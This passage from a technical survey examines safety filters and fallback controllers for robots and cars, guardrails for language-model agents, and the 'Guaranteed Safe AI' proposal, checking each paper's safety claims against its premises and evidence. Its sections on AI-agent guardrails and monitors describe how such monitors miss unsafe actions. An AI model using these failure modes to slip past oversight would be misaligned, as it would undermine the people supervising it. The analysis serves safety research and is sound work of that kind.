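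An optimizer chooses when to switch, but every feasible switching time is safe, so a poor solution only reduces performance. While the machine is in the tube, the theorem also allows the layer to switch immediately, without waiting for the optimizer. Berrueta and colleagues tested the method on a full-size racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line at the limits of its grip. The certificate doesn't cover a car that has already left the tube.

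### A robot arm that can abort its task

Lunardi and colleagues developed a fallback for predictive controllers that use a learned safe set. Their neural network takes a robot arm's posture and direction of motion and predicts the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within 45 control steps. They trained it on 600,000 examples, each from an optimization that searched for this speed. Because the network makes errors, the controller reduces the predicted speed by an adjustable safety margin.

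The set may not be control-invariant, so the planning problem can become infeasible. In the simplest version of the controller, every plan must end in the set, and a failed solve starts a safe abort:

1. The arm continues along its last valid plan while one processor keeps trying to solve the planning problem.
2. A second processor looks for a path from the last state of that plan to a standstill. Only the constraints matter, so the cost function is a constant.
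3. If planning succeeds again in the meantime, the arm resumes its task. Otherwise it reaches the end of the old plan and follows the abort path to a stop.

Under the lemma, the arm never violates a constraint if two main assumptions hold. From every state in the learned set, the arm must be able to stop safely within the chosen number of steps, and the second processor must find the abort path before the arm reaches the end of its old plan. The lemma also assumes that the arm moves as the model predicts, because the abort path starts at a predicted state. The lemma doesn't require the learned set to be invariant.

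The second processor has 100 milliseconds, which is 20 planning steps of 5 milliseconds each. Allowing more steps for stopping enlarges the safe set, which lets the arm move faster, but makes the abort problem take longer to solve.

Two other controllers can place the safe-set constraint on an earlier planned state. The receding-constraint version, the planner described earlier, moves the constraint closer at each solve. The parallel version tries the constraint at every planned state and uses the latest one that works. These controllers may leave less time to compute an abort, so Lunardi and colleagues cut that computation to a single solver iteration, which fits into one control step and removes the need for a second processor. In simulation, a single iteration produced as many safe aborts as running the solver to convergence.

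Six controllers each ran 400 simulations of an arm reaching for a target close to a ball and the ground, all from the same random starting positions. A run failed if the arm hit a joint limit or its tip hit an obstacle. As noted earlier, almost 70 percent of runs failed without a terminal condition at the shortest horizon, and none failed when every plan had to end at rest. But with a 45-step horizon, the controller that had to end every plan at rest had an objective value more than 30 percent above the optimum, compared with about 15 to 18 percent for the controllers with the learned set. With a safety margin above 30 percent, the receding-constraint version failed in fewer than 2 percent of runs.

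At horizons of up to 30 steps, all three controllers with a safe abort failed less often than one that used the learned set only as a soft terminal constraint. The soft-constrained controller also had no abort procedure and no checks to reject bad plans, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the constraint is placed.

Lunardi and colleagues also timed 423 abort solves. The solves took 1.71 milliseconds on average, and all but one (99.76 percent) took less than the 5 milliseconds available. However, the lemma requires every answer to arrive on time. An answer that arrives on time may still be unusable, because a single iteration may end at a path that violates the constraints.

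The paper acknowledges further gaps between the theory and the program. The learned set is not guaranteed to satisfy the theory's assumptions. The program checks each new plan against the state limits and obstacles, but not against the learned set, because doing so caused many unnecessary aborts. In one run shown in the paper, the planned state that should have been in the set was sometimes slightly outside it, and an abort from such a state may have no solution.

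In a test of how far the set was from being invariant, the solver failed to confirm ordinary control invariance for 0.91 percent of 100,000 states near the set's edge. For the weakest of the paper's conditions, which lets the state leave the set and return later, it failed for 0.02 percent. Some of these failures may be solver stalls, so the true shares of states that violate the conditions could be lower.

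On a real six-joint arm, the receding-constraint controller followed a box held by a person without violating a limit, even when the person led it toward obstacles. But only 92 percent of the control cycles finished within the 10 milliseconds allowed. Because of friction in the joints, the controller planned from the state it had previously predicted rather than the measured one, so the experiment didn't test how it responds when the arm strays from its plan.

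### When the fallback is also an optimization problem

The shorter-horizon problem of Wabersich and Zeilinger and the abort problem of Lunardi and colleagues both need a solver, but a failed solve has different consequences in each. With an exact model, the layer already has a solution to the shorter-horizon problem in memory, so it can use the stored inputs if the second solve fails. The layer has no stored solution to the abort problem, though one should exist if the learned set is correct. If that solve fails, the arm reaches the end of its old plan, possibly still moving fast, without a command for the next step.

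The two solves can also fail for the same reason. If another program has overloaded the processor, the abort will probably be late too. A second processor helps against overload, but not against a misplaced obstacle on the map or an error in the model, because both solves use the same data. In the single-iteration version, the abort also shares its processor and solution method with the planner.

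Full braking could be a last resort for the arm because it needs no solver. But nobody has checked the braking path, so the arm may hit an obstacle as it stops.

It is safer to compute the abort path before the arm depends on it. The controller would accept a new plan only after finding and checking a path to a standstill from the plan's last state. If that search failed, the controller would keep the old plan, which already had such a path. This requires a second solve for every new plan, including the many that never lead to an abort.

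Lunardi and colleagues tried a related idea in simulation. They forced each new plan to pass through the same safe state as the previous one, so that an abort path computed in advance would start exactly there. The controller performed poorly because it could no longer move that state as the task progressed.

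## Safety guarantees claimed for learned policies and language models

The five premises also apply when the nominal command comes from a neural network or a language model. A paper about such a system may contain theorems and call the system safe without proving most of the premises.

### A filter around a parking policy

Jun and Joa's filter works with a learned policy that proposes several maneuvers at once. In their parking simulations, four neural networks, each trained to reach a different space, supply four weighted paths. A conventional filter corrects the path with the highest weight. Jun and Joa instead combine all four into one probability distribution and search for the most probable path that respects the input limits and avoids the obstacles. If a wall blocks the preferred side, the search can move to the other side without a separate switching rule.

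They prove two theorems, neither of which is about collisions. The first is that the chosen path scores at least as high as the best permitted path for any single maneuver. This assumes that a permitted path exists (premise 1) and that the solver finds the global optimum, but their solver finds local optima. The second theorem limits how much reward the policy loses through filtering. The limit depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the filtered policy departs from the original. If the filter outputs one exact command and the policy draws its commands from a continuous distribution, this divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

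The evidence about collisions comes from tests in 100 scenarios, half of them with a blocking wall. The new filter caused no collisions with a horizon of either one or two seconds, and the vehicle reached a parking space in 98 and 99 scenarios, respectively. With no collisions in 100 scenarios, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

The simulated car also makes premise 1 unusually easy to meet. It reaches any commanded speed between 0 and 3 metres per second after one 0.1-second step, so it can stop within 30 centimetres. Once the filter has a valid plan, the car can follow it for one step, then command zero speed and stop at the next planned position. A permitted plan therefore exists at every later step, even without a terminal set. This argument would not apply to a car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second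 squared, because it needs three seconds to stop, which is longer than either horizon.

Jun and Joa acknowledge that their formulation doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility, and they leave terminal sets and backup policies to future work. They don't specify what command to send when the solver finds no plan. Their tests don't establish premise 3 either. With the longer horizon, their filter averaged about 80 of the 100 milliseconds available per step. A comparison filter that solves a separate problem for each maneuver averaged 237 milliseconds in one layout and 351 in the other. The tests still used its commands, so the simulation must have waited for them.

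Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) state the limits of their claim more fully in *Predictive Semantic Safety*. Their filter also accepts commands from any policy. A model that interprets images and text predicts how objects will move, for example that a loose ceiling fixture will fall, and the filter checks that a four-legged robot could still brake in time. They calibrated the predictions on 1,000 trajectories, and if new situations come from the same distribution as those trajectories, the predicted regions contain the listed objects at the chosen times with at least 95 percent probability.

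The filter constrains where the robot would be at fixed future moments if it started braking now. These positions don't change while the robot brakes, so braking satisfies the constraints if the braking path was safe to begin with. This avoids the infeasibility that can affect an ordinary backup QP, although constraints for fixed obstacles can still conflict with braking.

In simulation, the robot avoided collisions in 149 of 150 episodes, compared with 65 for a backup filter that used only the objects' current positions. The safety claim does not cover objects missing from the list or motion that the robot causes. If no valid prediction remains, the robot carries out an emergency response, which Kim and colleagues say does not itself certify safety.

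### Guardrails for agents that act through text

A guardrail for a language model usually classifies a request or an answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that blocking can be dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning its outputs cause actions. If the agent is steering a car toward an obstacle, suppressing its next output does not stop the car.

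They therefore model their guardrail on a safety filter:

- The *state* z is a language model's encoding of the agent's recent text observations and actions. The agent never observes the state of the world directly.
- The *monitor* Q(z, a) estimates the smallest safety margin that would ever occur if the agent took action a now and the fallback then did its best. The margin might be the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget.
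- The *fallback policy* chooses the action with the highest Q.

If Q is positive, the agent's action goes ahead; otherwise the fallback's action replaces it. Model predictive shielding makes the same decision by simulation. In a predictable world, an exact Q would keep the agent safe wherever that is possible and intervene only when necessary.

In practice, Q comes from a language model with a billion parameters, which Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned by reinforcement learning in simulators. The basic training rule is

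Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)},

where ℓ is the margin, s′ and z′ are the next world state and its encoding, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes learning stable but also makes Q too optimistic. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure, when it drops to −1. Q is then positive if the failure is at least about 70 steps away, even with perfect training. The driving tests used a variant of this rule that also takes reaching the goal into account.

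In those tests, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and a language model used a text description to choose whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. The table shows the results when each guardrail's fallback controlled the car for the whole run.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on text by Pandya and colleagues | 77.3% | 18.8% |
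| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The trained fallback did much better than these general models from 2024 and 2025. The guardrail's monitor was less dependable and flagged only 56 percent of the actions after which the trained fallback failed to keep the car safe. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover.

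They also trained a conventional guardrail that stops when it predicts that the next action will cause an immediate failure. It had the lowest failure rate when protecting other language models, but only because stopping ended the simulation. Adding a fallback policy hardly helped, because the alarm often came too late for a recovery.

In a shopping test, the guardrail had to bring a basket within a 50-dollar budget by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight baskets, as did GPT-4o, while the small model without the safety training succeeded with five. Premise 1 can be checked exactly here by removing the five most expensive items and seeing whether the rest cost at most 50 dollars. A short program could therefore solve every solvable basket, so this test provides little evidence about tasks where no such formula exists.

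In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct steering action and the guardrail had to phrase it persuasively, so the action helped only if the driver followed the advice. The advice cut the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 percent with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8 to 57.1 percent with one who listened only to urgent warnings.

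The table shows what the guardrail has in place of each premise.

| Premise | What the guardrail relies on |
|---|---|
| 1. A safe action exists | the sign of a learned estimate |
| 2. The layer finds it | the action with the highest estimate, whether or not it is safe |
| 3. It takes effect in time | a simulation that waits for each decision |
| 4. Safety holds between decisions | margins at separate time steps |
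| 5. The model and state estimate are accurate | a text description, a learned encoding and a simulator |

A QP solver can prove that its constraints conflict, whereas this guardrail always returns an action. If Q is wrongly positive, the fallback does not run.

### "Guaranteed Safe AI"

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It would come from three components:

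- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The cart's equations of motion are the world model, p ≥ 0 is the specification, and the CBF theorem supplies the proof. All three are much harder to write down for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice.

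The proof is about the model, so its implications for the real world depend on premise 5. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a safety layer that solves 200 problems per second, even an ε of one in a million reduces this bound to 49 percent after an hour.

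In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive such proofs. Dickson also says the framework's advocates promise failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that this is inaccurate, because the specification can allow a stated probability of harm.

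Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Tube MPC relies on the same idea, but a bound that is too loose can leave it with no permitted plan. Engineers can often find useful bounds for physical quantities, such as how fast a pedestrian can run, but one commenter asked Ammann how anyone would construct a sound bound on human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for every behavior in a specified set. If that set has to include everything a persuasive AI could talk someone into, the verifier may reject almost every useful output.

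The proposal also includes a fallback similar to the Simplex architecture. While the system runs, a monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong. If it finds any, a trustworthy backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. In the proposal's driving example, the backup enforces a smaller specification under weaker assumptions about the surroundings. It needs weaker assumptions because if it were verified with the same world model, its proof would become invalid at the same time as the main controller's.

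Such monitoring is useful when a guarantee is conditional, because it can check premise 5 during operation. A critic who commented on Ammann's reply called it an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that many of the capabilities the phase was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. In May 2026, Ammann, the new director, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million for that phase would go to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also judged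 it less likely that countries would agree in time to let powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme, which ends in 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity, where formal verification has a track record. Ammann cites an American defense project whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The programme is due to extend to physical systems as the tools mature, with proofs that cover the main controller, monitor and backup together.

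### If every guarantee is conditional

Dalrymple and colleagues answer critics of the world model by arguing that any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. The same defense applies to safety layers. A theorem that a system stays safe if certain premises hold is still true when a premise fails, so a solver that times out does not refute it.

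This is correct about theorems, but the claim that a particular robot is safe is unconditional. Anyone who bases that claim on the theorem also asserts that the premises hold for this robot, and needs evidence that they do. If a premise fails, the theorem no longer supports the claim, although the robot may still be safe.

Some conditions are also much easier to check than others. An engineer can verify that the cart's gain times its top speed is at most its braking limit. But the papers Kim criticized assume that a safe controller exists, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

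The abstract of *From Refusal to Recovery* states that experiments show the guardrails can "reliably steer LLM agents clear of catastrophic outcomes". This work can be partly defended. Errors in the learned Q do not refute the mathematics of an exact Q, and Pandya and colleagues say in an appendix that they offer no formal guarantee, though they suggest that statistical methods could provide one after training. Some of the failures may also have been unavoidable, since even the guardrail with access to the true state sometimes failed.

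But the quoted sentence is about what the guardrails achieve, so its truth depends on whether the learned Q is good enough in the states the agents reach. In the driving test, the fallback failed in nearly one run in five, and the monitor approved 44 percent of the actions from which that fallback could not recover. The shopping test had seven successes in eight baskets. Even if the baskets were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 47 to 99.7 percent. The experiments support the claim that training on consequences made a small model much safer in these simulations, but they do not justify the word "reliably".
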